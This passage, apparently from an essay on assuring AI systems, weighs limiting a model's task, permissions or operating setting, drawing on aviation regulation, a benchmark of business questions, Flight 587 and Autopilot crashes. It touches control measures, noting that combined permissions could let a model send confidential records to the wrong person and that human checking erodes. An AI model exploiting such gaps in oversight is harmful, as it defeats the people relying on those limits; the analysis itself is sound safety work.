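One option is to limit the model's task, its permissions or the setting in which people use it, instead of trying to describe every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how aviation regulators already use versions of all three for learned components. The FAA wants to start with narrow functions that can do little harm. EASA groups systems by how they divide control between the machine and people. The FAA also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain early experience.

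An airline that uses a language model to summarise maintenance records could limit it to that task, give it read-only access, and allow only trained staff at one base to use it. None of these limits restricts what the records may contain. They might include photographs of handwriting, unusual abbreviations, or entries that contradict each other, or they might omit a fault that two crews have seen.

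Evidence from business questions supports this objection, at least for limits on tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested leading models on questions drawn from 238 business cases. Average scores for six types of question ranged only from 82.3% to 87.2%. Question type and discipline together explained little of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. A company that restricted its model to, say, non-numerical marketing questions would therefore learn little about which answers to distrust. Because the rest of the variation was between cases, the company would probably learn more from testing the model on its own documents than from any task label.

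Limits on permissions are stronger because they can reduce harm without anyone having to predict the model's inputs. If the model can't change a maintenance record, no input will make it delete one. The learned altitude adviser was an easy first case for the FAA for a similar reason. But permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A model that is allowed to read confidential records and send email could send those records to the wrong person. The rudder limiter on Flight 587 had a similar weakness, because it limited each rudder movement but not the sequence of movements.

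Permissions also depend on people continuing to check the model's work. The driver in the Williston crash had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In a survey cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as fully self-driving. A mechanic who has read hundreds of accurate summaries may likewise stop opening the original records. The model's summaries would then determine which faults anyone looked at, even though the model was only permitted to give advice.

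A limit on the setting changes who can be harmed and which inputs are common, but it doesn't exclude rare inputs. The Philadelphia work zone was on an approved highway, and the airline's chosen base will occasionally receive an aircraft with an unfamiliar fault.

Experimental aircraft are probably a closer precedent for general-purpose models than certified airliners. US rules let them fly without the usual proof that the design is safe, but prohibit carrying paying passengers and generally keep the aircraft away from densely populated areas. These restrictions limit the harm from failures nobody predicted, but they don't establish that the aircraft is safe. An operator who wants to carry paying passengers needs a different certificate.
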